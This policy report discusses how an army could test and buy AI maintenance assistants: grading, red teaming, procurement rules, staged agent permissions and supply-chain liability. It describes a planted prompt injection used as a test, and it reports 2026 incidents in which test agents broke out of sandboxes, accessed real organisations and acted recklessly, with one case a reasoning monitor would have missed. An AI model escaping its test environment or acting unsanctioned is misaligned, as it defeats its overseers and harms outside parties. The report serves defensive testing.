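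kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.38 is rather poor. The table shows that both mechanics rejected only 12 of the 40 answers that at least one of them rejected. Before anyone compares suppliers, the testers need to find out what the two mechanics disagree about. Perhaps one rejects any answer without a page number and the other doesn't require one. The testers can then write a clearer grading guide and try it on new answers. Graders also shouldn't know which supplier's model wrote an answer.

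Grading 900 answers by hand is slow, so testers often use another language model to do it. This can work, but such models may give higher marks to long answers or answers in their own style. The testers should compare the model's grades with the mechanics' grades on a sample, and check the dangerous answers separately. If the mechanics marked 50 answers as dangerous and the model passed six of them, people should read every answer that involves a safety step, even if the model's grades closely match the mechanics' overall.

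### Adversarial tests by people

In adversarial testing, or "red teaming", people try to make a system fail. They might press the assistant to approve a damaged part, or hide an instruction in a scanned manual to see whether the assistant follows it. A person who knows the work can find failures that nobody thought to cover in a question set.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has tried this with large groups. After an exercise in spring 2024 that paid participants for what they found, it sponsored another in military medicine, run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed forces, tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO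 Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, which reproduces the announcement, reports more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

Some coverage left out the word "potential", as in MeriTalk's headline *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*. Eight hundred findings is about four per participant, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts. Even that rate wouldn't show how often the chatbots fail in normal consultations, because participants were trying to break them. The findings are still useful to whoever has to fix the product or decide where to test next. An army could turn each confirmed failure into a test question that every later version must pass, with some variations so that a supplier can't simply patch the original wording.

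A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the exercise complemented the department's efforts to speed up adoption of generative AI. A testing programme can reasonably have that aim, provided that a bad enough result can also delay a purchase.

### The Pentagon's guidance and a shared test platform

In February 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, to develop a way of testing language models for military use. In December 2024 the CDAO published a toolkit on the responsible use of generative AI, with guidelines for project teams. This work gives programme offices somewhere to start, but it is advice and doesn't bind operational testers as a manual would.

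The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls the existing efforts "vendor-led" and proposes a formal programme under the CDAO. The department would set common safety thresholds for purchases, repeat the tests throughout a model's life, and keep the benchmarks in a repository. Independence from vendors is a good reason to set up such a programme, because a company that sells data to model developers has an interest in how the models score. A repository would save small programmes a lot of work, but suppliers would be tempted to train their models for the questions in it, so each programme should keep some questions of its own.

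NIST has begun building the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme announced in July 2026 that addresses the problem of leaked questions by keeping test data in a closed environment and bringing the models to it. Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). A data provider contributes a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

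The platform opened with three tests and results from a single model, and it will accept only a few more of each in the first of four planned phases. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video, so none covers anything like a mechanic's question. NIST also warns that a model's results on these tasks may not resemble its results on new ones.

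An army could offer its repair questions as a dataset. NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information and intends the platform to handle operational data of that kind. But NIST publishes each model's results under its name, and an army might not want to reveal which repairs its assistant gets wrong. The platform would also test only the models that companies submit, which may not include Harrow's combination of model, search index and prompt.

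### What sellers of language models must document

A White House executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

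The details are in a memo from OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo covers the military departments but exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there as well. Agencies must request four things in every solicitation for a language model:

- the acceptable use policy
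- a model, system or data card
- materials that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If the use calls for it, an agency can ask for more information, including system prompts, filters, training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. It can also ask for the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests, and for scores on honesty and accuracy with both clear and ambiguous questions. A seller that did not develop the model may have to disclose any fine-tuning, prompts or filters it added. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

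On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy office, turned this into instructions for military buyers. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates. One helps the office that needs the product choose how much documentation to request, one specifies what bidders should submit, and one supplies contract language. Every part of the department must comply with the White House's directives, but each can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of its purchase.

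Harrow probably has to answer the request even though Northlake gives its model away. The memo exempts models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence, but the army is buying a product from Harrow, and agencies must also ask about models inside other software. Harrow can probably find most of the answers in its AI bill of materials. The rest of the work is also useful for ordinary testing, since a model that flags uncertainty about a torque setting is safer than one that guesses.

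### Whether to measure neutrality

The OMB memo sets no pass mark for either principle. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo bans no specific model and only requires information. But the memo also tells agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. A single embarrassing screenshot could then put a supplier's contract at risk. Measuring how well a model complies with the principles would protect the supplier from that and help the buyer.

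Armed forces also have a reason to measure bias. An intelligence officer might ask a model to summarise foreign news about a ceasefire. If the summary consistently casts more doubt on one side's claims, it could mislead the officer even if every sentence is true.

The memo mentions one method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, testers could ask for the best case for the government's ceasefire offer, then use the same wording to ask for the best case for the rebels' offer. Graders compare the refusals, warnings and quality of argument. If the model refuses 30 of 100 requests for one side and four of the matching requests for the other, the developer needs to explain the difference.

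Critics can reply that equal treatment is sometimes inaccurate. If the government has published satellite pictures of its withdrawal and the rebels have published nothing, a truthful summary should treat their claims differently. A model trained to produce matching answers would then violate the first principle to satisfy the second. Someone also has to decide which questions are settled, and here it is an administration with strong views of its own. Its order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas". Companies that want government contracts might change how their models answer everyone, including people who disagree with the administration.

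The objection to a single neutrality score is convincing, because the score would combine accuracy, refusals and tone, and hide the choice of topics. Narrower measures are still worthwhile. Testers can compare refusal rates on paired requests, check factual claims against evidence, and publish how they chose the topics, which should come from the planned use. Vought's memo itself suggests that truth-seeking matters more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and the same surely applies to a tool that looks up parts such as bolts.

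### Trying an agent with limited permissions

With an agent, testers have to examine what it does as well as what it writes. Suppose Harrow offers a new version of the assistant that can order spare parts. The army could extend its permissions in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What testers check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the manuals and stock lists | Does it identify the right part? |
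| 2 | Draft orders in a copy of the ordering system | Are the part, quantity and address correct? |
| 3 | Draft real orders, which a mechanic must approve | Do mechanics catch the wrong ones? |
| 4 | Place real orders below a price limit | Do the limit and the stop button work? |

The ordering software should enforce the price limit, because the model might ignore an instruction in the prompt or an attacker might override it. Testers can plant a line in a manual telling the agent to order 50 engines. If the agent tries to place the order, it fails the test, but the software should still reject the order.

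After each run, testers should check the ordering system itself, because an agent can report success when it has done nothing or done the wrong thing. They should also look for side effects, such as a cancelled order from another unit. Long tasks need particular attention because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 82% of the time, unless it corrects its mistakes.

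Testers need to count forbidden actions separately. If the agent takes none in 299 independent runs, testers can be 95% confident that it would take them in fewer than 1% of runs. A brigade that uses the agent to place 2,000 orders a month could still see forbidden actions in almost 20 of them.

### Checking the test environment

A trial at the second stage is safe only if the copy of the ordering system is separate from the real one. If the copy still forwards orders to the depot, a test could send real gearboxes to Norway. In 2026, even specialists made this kind of mistake.

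On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had left a "highly isolated" test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the environment had both thought it was sealed, and the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

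OpenAI (2026) reported a similar misconfiguration at the same firm in August, along with an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute found no resulting harm. Its security staff discovered the activity through general monitoring of data transfers, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

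Anthropic first attributed its incidents mainly to the faulty set-up, because the models had repeatedly described the systems as simulated. In September, after a fuller investigation that also found a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not predicted misbehaviour this serious. One kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the worst case because it would have classified that reasoning as sound. Testers should therefore monitor an agent's actions and network traffic as well as its explanations.

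All these tests involved hacking tasks and models with some safeguards switched off, so they are poor evidence of what a maintenance agent would do. They are much better evidence about test environments. The practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) transfer easily to Harrow's agent:

- **Verify the isolation before every test.** Engineers check the settings, then have the model try to get out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. For Harrow's agent, they should also send a dummy order and confirm that nothing arrives at the depot.
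- **Write limits as instructions.** "Do not contact the depot" remains valid if someone has left a connection open. "You are not connected to the depot" becomes false.
- **Make sure the task is possible.** An agent that can't finish by the permitted route may look for another one. In some of the British runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.
- **Monitor the test live.** The monitor needs to know the limits and be able to stop the run.

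If an outside firm runs the test, the contract should also specify who handles passwords, when the firm must stop, and whom it must notify. OpenAI said it would review these points in its own arrangements.

A sealed copy is less realistic than the system soldiers will use. Testers can reduce the difference by replaying recorded replies from the depot, but they can't remove it entirely, and an agent may behave differently when it identifies its surroundings as a simulation. In Anthropic's re-creation of its most serious incident, newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The company is cautious about what this implies for real systems. A good result in the copy therefore supports letting the agent draft real orders for a mechanic's approval, but not yet letting it place them.

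The army also needs to know when a model shows worrying behaviour in someone else's test. Vincent reports that the proposed Senate bill would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to report such behaviour within seven days of finding that it is material. The bill would not cover Harrow, whose deals are smaller. The army can put the same duty in Harrow's contract, but Harrow can only pass on what Northlake tells it.

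## Scaling the requirements for organisations that deploy models they did not train

Section 1513(b)(2) of the FY2026 NDAA makes some allowance for firms like Harrow, which can pass on only what their suppliers tell them. The Department of Defense must write security rules for AI contractors, and the section requires it to tailor them narrowly, as far as practicable, to the AI that each firm develops, deploys, stores or hosts. The department must also calibrate the rules to the different tasks involved. A company that only rents out computers should therefore have different duties from the company that trained the model.

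### Proportion and cost in section 1513

Another clause requires security in proportion to the national security or foreign policy risk that would arise if someone stole or tampered with the technology. This works well for the maintenance assistant. Anyone can download Northlake's open weights, so Harrow has little reason to guard its copy against theft, though it must still prevent tampering. Harrow's adapter might reveal the army's repair records, so the adapter needs protection against both theft and tampering.

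The clause doesn't mention wrong answers, so if the assistant gives the wrong bolt setting and nobody has tampered with it, the error falls outside this measure of risk. The section is therefore little help in deciding how much testing a deployer should do.

The department must also weigh costs and benefits to itself, to national security and to American technological leadership, including the harm from slowing AI development and deployment. Where feasible, officials must be able to compare competing requirements openly and see the trade-offs between them. A small supplier's expenses are not among the listed costs, but they would count indirectly if they drove the supplier away and left the department with fewer products to choose from.

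The section leaves much to whoever writes the rules. It doesn't specify how to treat a company with two roles, or whether fine-tuning counts as development. It applies to firms that have a contract or other agreement with the department. Northlake has none, because it only published its weights. The rules could therefore apply to it only through Harrow, and Northlake could refuse to accept them.

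The answers could take years. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with a provision in the FY2020 defence policy law and had only recently come into effect. Until then, contracting officers have to decide for themselves what to ask of a deployer.

### Control, inquiry and disclosure

A reasonable principle is that a firm is responsible for what it controls, gets what information it can from its supplier, and declares what it cannot know. Harrow would be responsible for its adapter, ask Northlake about the base model, and enter "unknown" where Northlake will not reply. The principle works fairly well, but each part needs some care.

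Control has to include the choice of supplier. Harrow had no say in how Northlake trained the model, but it chose Northlake. If a competing model performs about as well and comes with a complete list of its ancestors, the army can fairly count Harrow's choice against its bid.

Some faults come from the way the parts fit together. Suppose Northlake warns in its model card that the model can overlook details in long texts. Harrow's search sends the model twelve pages with each question, and the model misses a safety warning on the seventh page. Northlake disclosed the weakness, and the manual was correct. Harrow should answer for how the parts work together, even though it can't inspect all of them, because it combined them and nobody further up the supply chain knows what the complete system looks like.

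The information a firm can obtain about a model depends on its bargaining power. In his memo on language models, Vought accepts that when an agency buys through a reseller or integrator, the information available depends on the developer's cooperation. In the guidance that Harper describes, the Pentagon likewise expects more information from sources closer to the developer. Northlake might ignore an email from a company with 15 employees but answer the same question from the Army. The contracting officer should therefore be prepared to ask Northlake directly, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and Harrow should be able to show that it asked in writing.

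Declaring a gap doesn't always make it acceptable. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* reads the FY2026 ban on DeepSeek's AI as also covering developers based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. On Kraus's narrower reading, the defence secretary need only consider restricting such companies. If Freshfields is right, Harrow could not build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for this contract. And if Harrow declared the base model's producer unknown, the army could not tell whether the purchase was legal.

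### Who carries the risk of the unknown part

If one of the unnamed models in Northlake's lineage turns out to come from a barred company and the army has to withdraw the assistant, somebody has to pay for the withdrawal.

In civilian procurement, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other federal agencies can order from, recently addressed this problem in a clause for purchases of language models. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system is capped at 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order, Harrow would pay at most $100,000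 of that cost, a risk a small firm can plan for, and the government would bear the rest.

Commercial sellers had asked for more protection. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) proposed a "safe harbour" under which contractors would not be liable for a breach caused by a model provider's refusal to change its terms or disclose information. The coalition objected, for example, to a draft requirement that contractors certify within 30 days of the award whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign rules. Providers typically don't share that information with customers.

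The coalition is right that a firm shouldn't have to certify something it can't find out. But an unconditional safe harbour would give firms a reason to choose the suppliers that disclose the least. A fairer rule would excuse only gaps that the seller declared before the award and tried to fill. The army would then know what was missing, and could pay less, test more or buy from someone else.

A declaration also protects the seller. The False Claims Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as well as outright lies, so Harrow can't safely sign a clean certificate without asking Northlake. If Harrow has asked and received no answer, it can truthfully declare "unknown".

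Contracts can transfer only financial risk, and only up to the amount the seller can pay. A $5 million warranty from a company with $300,000 in the bank is worth about $300,000. The mechanic underneath the truck still bears the physical risk. The army should therefore treat any serious unknown as its own problem when it decides how much to test, even if Harrow has agreed to pay for the consequences.

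### Three sellers of the same assistant

Suppose three companies offer the army a maintenance assistant. Orrin, a larger firm, trained its own language model. Harrow fine-tuned Northlake's open-weight model. Tidewell sends each question to a bigger model that Northlake runs on its own servers. The three products could look identical on a mechanic's tablet, but the companies can supply very different records.

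| Entry in the record | Orrin: own model | Harrow: fine-tuned model | Tidewell: hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Yes | Yes, for the base model and the adapter | Yes, if Northlake offers fixed versions |
| Hash of the weights | Yes | Yes, for both files | No |
| Lineage | Yes | Adapter fully; base model as far as Northlake discloses it | As far as Northlake discloses it |
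| Original training data | Yes, though probably only in outline for web pages | No | No |
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | Yes, for the adapter | No |
| Prompts and filters | Yes | Yes | Its own, but not any that Northlake adds |
| Document store and tool permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chips and cloud region | Yes, with the host's help | Yes, with the host's help | Perhaps the region, if Northlake commits to one |

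The sellers also have different tests to run and different evidence to borrow:

| | Orrin | Harrow | Tidewell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the seller must run | The model's general ability and safeguards, checks for poisoned training data, and the complete assistant | The adapter's effect on the base model, and the complete assistant | The complete assistant, through the hosted service that mechanics will use |
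| Evidence it can take from the developer | None, because Orrin is the developer | Northlake's model card, test results and signature for the base model | Northlake's model card and test results, and any security approval of the service |
| Main gaps | Independent evidence about the model | The base model's training data and unnamed ancestors | The weights, all the training data, and proof of which version answered |

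Orrin can fill in nearly the whole record, but that doesn't make its assistant the safest. Perhaps only a few hundred people have ever used Orrin's model, while thousands of users and researchers have looked for faults in Northlake's. All the evidence about Orrin's model comes from the company selling it. The army would need to test the model's basic abilities itself or pay an independent tester to do it.

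Harrow has more to test than Tidewell because Harrow changed the weights. It has to find out what the model gained and lost from training on the repair records.

Tidewell has the least complete record, yet its assistant may give the best answers because it uses Northlake's hosted model, which is larger than the one Harrow downloaded. A buyer that scored bids by the number of completed fields would miss this. However, Tidewell can't prove which model answered a question, so it needs a contract with Northlake for a fixed version. The army should see the relevant terms before it relies on any test.

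The three firms have the same duties for the prompts they write, the manuals they index and the permissions they give the assistant. Tidewell is still expected to know about a badly scanned manual, even though it didn't train the model.

### Which developer evidence carries over

Northlake's evidence is useful to Harrow and Tidewell only if it is about the model they use. Harrow can check this with a hash, while Tidewell has to trust the version name. The settings matter too. If Northlake let the model write out long reasoning before each answer and Tidewell turns that off to save money, Northlake's scores may be too high for Tidewell's product.

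| Evidence from Northlake | Model used unchanged | Model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on general tasks | Useful for choosing which models to try | Repeat a sample |
| Known weaknesses | Assume they remain | Assume they remain, and look for new ones |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | A rough guide, since prompts can change it | Test again |
| Accuracy on the army's manuals | None | None |
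| Use by the army's mechanics | None | None |
| Actions under the army's permissions | None | None |

The weaknesses a developer reports in its model are more likely to appear in a deployer's use than the strengths it reports. If Northlake reports that its model often misreads tables, Harrow should expect trouble with tables of torque settings until its own tests show otherwise. But if Northlake reports that the model reads tables well, the result may not hold for the army's tables, because Northlake probably tested clean ones and the army's may be crooked scans from 1987.

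The last three rows never carry over, because Northlake has no access to the manuals, the mechanics or the ordering system. Suppose Harrow and Tidewell use models with the same published score for answering questions from documents, but Harrow's assistant gets 88% of the army's own questions right and Tidewell's gets 74%, because Tidewell's index separates the tables from their headings. The army could not have predicted this difference from anything Northlake published.

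Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour that nobody meant to change. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a language model on harmless examples could weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Harrow can check for this by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same 300 requests for unsafe shortcuts. If the original refuses 291 and the fine-tuned model refuses 252, the refusal rate has fallen from 97% to 84%. Northlake's published figure then no longer describes Harrow's product, and Harrow has to correct the problem or add a filter.

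### When fine-tuning turns a deployer into a developer

American defence rules set no threshold at which a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act suggest, as a rough test, that a firm becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Act exempts purely military AI.

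Harrow's adapter would use a tiny fraction of that, so Harrow would remain a deployer. Such a threshold may suit a regulator that doesn't want to burden thousands of small firms. It is a poor guide for an army, because a few hundred poisoned repair records could make the assistant dangerous with very little computing.

For a military contract, it makes more sense to treat a firm as the developer of whatever it changes in the weights. Harrow would then have a developer's duties for the repair records, the training process and the behaviour of the combined model. It would not have to account for web pages that Northlake collected years earlier. How far those duties extend depends on what the firm does:

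- **Writing prompts or loading manuals** leaves the weights alone. The firm is a deployer.
- **Compressing the weights** produces a new file without any new training. The firm is still a deployer, but it must check what the compression changed.
- **Training an adapter on repair records** makes the firm the developer of the adapter. Northlake's evidence remains a useful starting point.
- **Retraining most of the model, merging it with another or removing its safeguards** makes Northlake's results too weak to rely on. For testing purposes, the firm should count as the developer of the whole model.

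Hosted fine-tuning is an awkward case because the company that chooses the data never holds the weights. For example, Tidewell might send repair records to Northlake, which would train a private version of the model on its own servers. Tidewell should then answer for the data and the test results, and Northlake for carrying out the training as agreed. Their contract needs to specify this, because neither company could investigate a fault alone.

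### Scaling by role, data, use or price

GSA tried several approaches to scaling within a year. Under its March 2026 draft, a contractor would have been responsible for every company that supplied AI at any level below it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The June draft instead scaled duties by role, with separate clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. A firm with several roles would have received several clauses.

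Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, noted that the role-based draft could reach fine-tuning and document-search firms that had never thought of themselves as government contractors. The draft also left integrators particularly exposed, because its rules on political neutrality covered the prompts and document collections they set up. That is a fair result of scaling by role, since integrators control their prompts.

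PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called it unworkable to pass the duties down to open-weight developers. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from a group that represents small technology companies, explained that firms typically accept open-source software "as is", under licences that disclaim responsibility. They therefore have no way to impose new terms on its authors.

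The final clause dropped the role definitions, and its duties now pass down to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia had an interest in the outcome because it publishes open-weight models, but its argument is sound for protecting secrets. Northlake receives every question from Tidewell's users and none from Harrow's, so it should have more duties in Tidewell's case.

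The argument is much weaker when applied to the quality of the answers. A fault in Northlake's weights affects the answers mechanics get from either product, whether or not Northlake handles any army data. An army that copied the GSA clause would still need separate terms on testing.

The final clause also treats models differently according to how much their developers publish. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that a "fully open" model has its design, weights, code and datasets available for inspection. Prime contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to such models. Northlake's model wouldn't qualify, because its training data remain private. The distinction seems reasonable, because an outsider can examine a fully open model without the developer's cooperation.

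**Risk of use.** A buyer can ask for more evidence when a failure would do more harm, whoever trained the model. Sellers have proposed a version of this that leaves out too much. In its *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement divided AI use into incidental use, supporting use that aids the work without driving it, and core use, and wanted the clause to cover only core use. A repair contractor whose staff use AI to help decide which trucks to fix first might then be exempt because the use is supporting, even if bad advice put half a convoy out of action.

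ACT suggested tying the clause to the amount and sensitivity of the government data that a model processes. It also pointed out a risk in the June draft, which exempted "common commercial products". The exemption might have covered a well-known chatbot because it was popular, while a small firm's specialised model had to comply.

**Contract value** is the easiest measure to apply. The proposed Senate bill would apply its reporting rules to contractors with AI deals of $100 million or more. That makes some sense for large developers, which have the information and staff to comply. Vincent notes that four AI companies received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. But price is a poor measure of danger. A $60,000 assistant that gives the wrong brake pressure can do more harm than a $10 million system that summarises meetings.

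An army could combine two of these measures, using the risk of the use to decide how much evidence it needs and the sellers' roles to decide who has to supply each piece. If the assistant only helps trainees revise, the army might accept Northlake's model card and a short test from any of the three sellers. If mechanics follow its instructions on brakes, the army needs strong evidence about brake repairs from all three. Orrin would produce all of its evidence itself, Harrow would test its fine-tuned version, and Tidewell would test through the hosted service. If a seller can't supply some of the evidence, the army would have to get it another way or restrict the assistant's use.

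### Certification in tiers

Courtney's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's 2026 acquisition symposium turns risk of use into a formal system. A joint board, chaired by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, would certify models in three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 1: low-risk office AI | Chatbots, document summaries, administrative automation | Automated security scans and performance benchmarks within 72 hours |
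| 2: mission support | Intelligence aids, logistics, predictive maintenance | A 15-day review when one service wants a model that another has certified |
| 3: safety-critical AI | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full assurance case under DoDM 5000.101, with joint approval |

An assurance case is an evidence-based argument, much like the British safety case.

The proposal's main attraction is that services could reuse each other's work. Courtney describes an Air Force model that monitors aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, it would currently start a new evaluation and wouldn't have to read the Air Force's results. A small supplier would benefit from reuse as much as the Navy, because it wouldn't have to prove the same things twice.

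The tiers could be hard to apply. The maintenance assistant is a chatbot, which suggests Tier 1, but it supports maintenance, which suggests Tier 2. A 72-hour scan would probably not show whether the assistant gives the right torque settings. Officials under pressure would be tempted to choose the faster tier, so the rules should assign each system to a tier based on the worst result its users could plausibly cause by trusting it.

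There are gaps in the upper tiers as well. The 15-day review assumes that another service has already certified the model, but the paper doesn't explain how that original certification would work. Tier 3, the strictest, relies on DoDM 5000.101, which excludes generative AI. A language model that recommends targets would be assigned to Tier 3, but there would be no applicable test procedures for it there.

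The proposal also makes little allowance for deployers. Every model would come with a seven-part AI bill of materials, including a complete training history that covers settings, computing infrastructure and intermediate versions. Orrin could supply this history, Harrow could supply it for the adapter, and Tidewell would depend entirely on Northlake for it. If the board rejected incomplete records, it would favour companies that train their own models, even if those models were no better. The board needs a rule for gaps, such as accepting declared unknowns in Tier 1 and asking for extra tests in Tier 2.

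Courtney gives no cost estimates and acknowledges this as a limitation. To stop the board from becoming a bottleneck, the paper proposes automatic approval provisions in Tier 1. It also proposes returning certification powers to the individual services if the board misses its published deadlines within its first 18 months. The deadline is a good incentive, but automatic approval would be risky for systems that officials put in the wrong tier.

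Pentagon leaders may prefer to waive requirements rather than scale them. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes a monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up under the January 2026 AI strategy, that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy also directs officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing. Waivers are decided case by case, whereas a tier reduces the evidence by a rule that suppliers can read in advance, so each waiver should at least record which test the board removed and who accepted the risk.

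### Small firms' costs and the danger of a gap

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever the size of the contract. If a record and a set of tests cost $80,000, they add 0.8% to a $10 million contract and 40% to a $200,000 one. Small firms also have fewer lawyers to work out what a vague requirement means. Freshfields expects the new AI security rules to extend deep into the supply chain regardless of a company's size.

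Reliable figures are scarce. ACT illustrates the burden with the price of government background investigations, which runs from $420 to $5,410 a person, and argues that firms could never vet everybody who contributes to an open-source project. At the lower price, vetting 1,000 contributors would cost $420,000. But the June draft did not require background investigations, so ACT is warning about how someone might read the draft, not estimating what firms would have paid.

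CMMC offers better evidence that cost and difficulty matter. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the Pentagon suspended the scheme's next phase partly because businesses were struggling to meet existing standards. These struggles support the case for simpler rules, but they also mean that some firms were not protecting information as well as they had promised.

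Larger commercial sellers object more to disclosure than to paperwork. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposed provisions in both chambers' bills that would presume broad government rights in everything a contractor delivers. A contractor would need clear and convincing evidence to justify tighter limits on those rights. Neither provision was law on 8 December 2026. Such a presumption could be particularly awkward for Harrow, which would have to prove the limits on a model that belongs to Northlake.

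Some of the sellers' complaints are easy to address. ACT objected that the government could judge a model by undisclosed methods, which would lead firms to raise prices to cover the risk. The army can solve this by publishing its measures and pass marks when it asks for bids, while keeping the test questions secret.

The case for firm requirements is that without them, buyers get whatever is cheapest to sell. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, which campaigned for the procurement rules, argues that the rules give vendors a commercial reason to build in protection against theft and poisoned data. This is plausible for Harrow, which wants the army's business, but less so for Northlake, which gives its weights away and may not care whether one small customer wins a contract.

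Exempting every supplier can leave nobody responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose nobody tested the assistant on wheel repairs, and a wheel comes off after a mechanic follows its advice. Northlake points to a licence that disclaims all liability. Harrow blames the base model, which it could not inspect. The host only ran the files it received, and the army had accepted a record full of unknown entries. Each of them may be partly right.

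An army can reduce the cost to small firms without creating this gap by doing the common work once. Suppose 40 companies build products on Northlake's model, and testing the base model costs $200,000 while testing each finished product costs $30,000. Separate tests would cost $9.2 million in total, compared with $1.4 million if the army tested the base model once and shared the results. Harrow would pay only to test its own work and to repeat a few checks on what fine-tuning had changed. The army could also supply a template for the record and, as ACT suggests, technical help.

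The contract should then name one party to answer for each kind of failure. For Harrow's assistant, the list could be short:

| Failure | Who answers to the army |
|---|---|
| The manual is wrong | Nobody; the army corrects its own manual |
| The search retrieves the wrong manual | Harrow |
| The adapter has learned a wrong setting from correct records | Harrow |
| The base model has a weakness that Northlake had disclosed | Harrow, which should have tested for it |
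| The base model has a fault that nobody knew about | Harrow repairs or replaces the model up to an agreed cost; the army bears the rest |
| The host runs the wrong version | Harrow, which can then claim against the host |

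## Accepting a system, monitoring it and testing it again after changes

A contract can settle who pays when an assistant fails, but an army official still has to decide whether mechanics may use it. By then the army has Harrow's bill of materials, test reports and a list of questions that nobody could answer. Before signing, the official has to judge whether the evidence supports approval.

### Turning evidence into an argument

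Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this step in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They work at the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. In their method, the programme starts with a claim about the system and then builds an assurance case to show that the claim is true. The main claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service.

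The work has three phases:

- **Prepare.** The programme describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, and agrees what evidence each needs and who will review it.
- **Establish.** Testers look for problems, engineers correct them, and the testers check the corrections. This continues until the reviewers accept the case.
- **Maintain.** The programme monitors the system and assesses it again when something important changes.

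Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate offices can each approve a system and still miss a danger. Security testers might check a robot's software for known vulnerabilities while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither would notice that a printed pattern could fool the camera and make the robot swerve. A shared argument can also save work, since the offices can reuse one another's tests.

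The framework sets no limits on error or risk, and it doesn't specify who should decide whether to accept a system. Two programmes could follow it faithfully and accept very different systems. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail to apply it.

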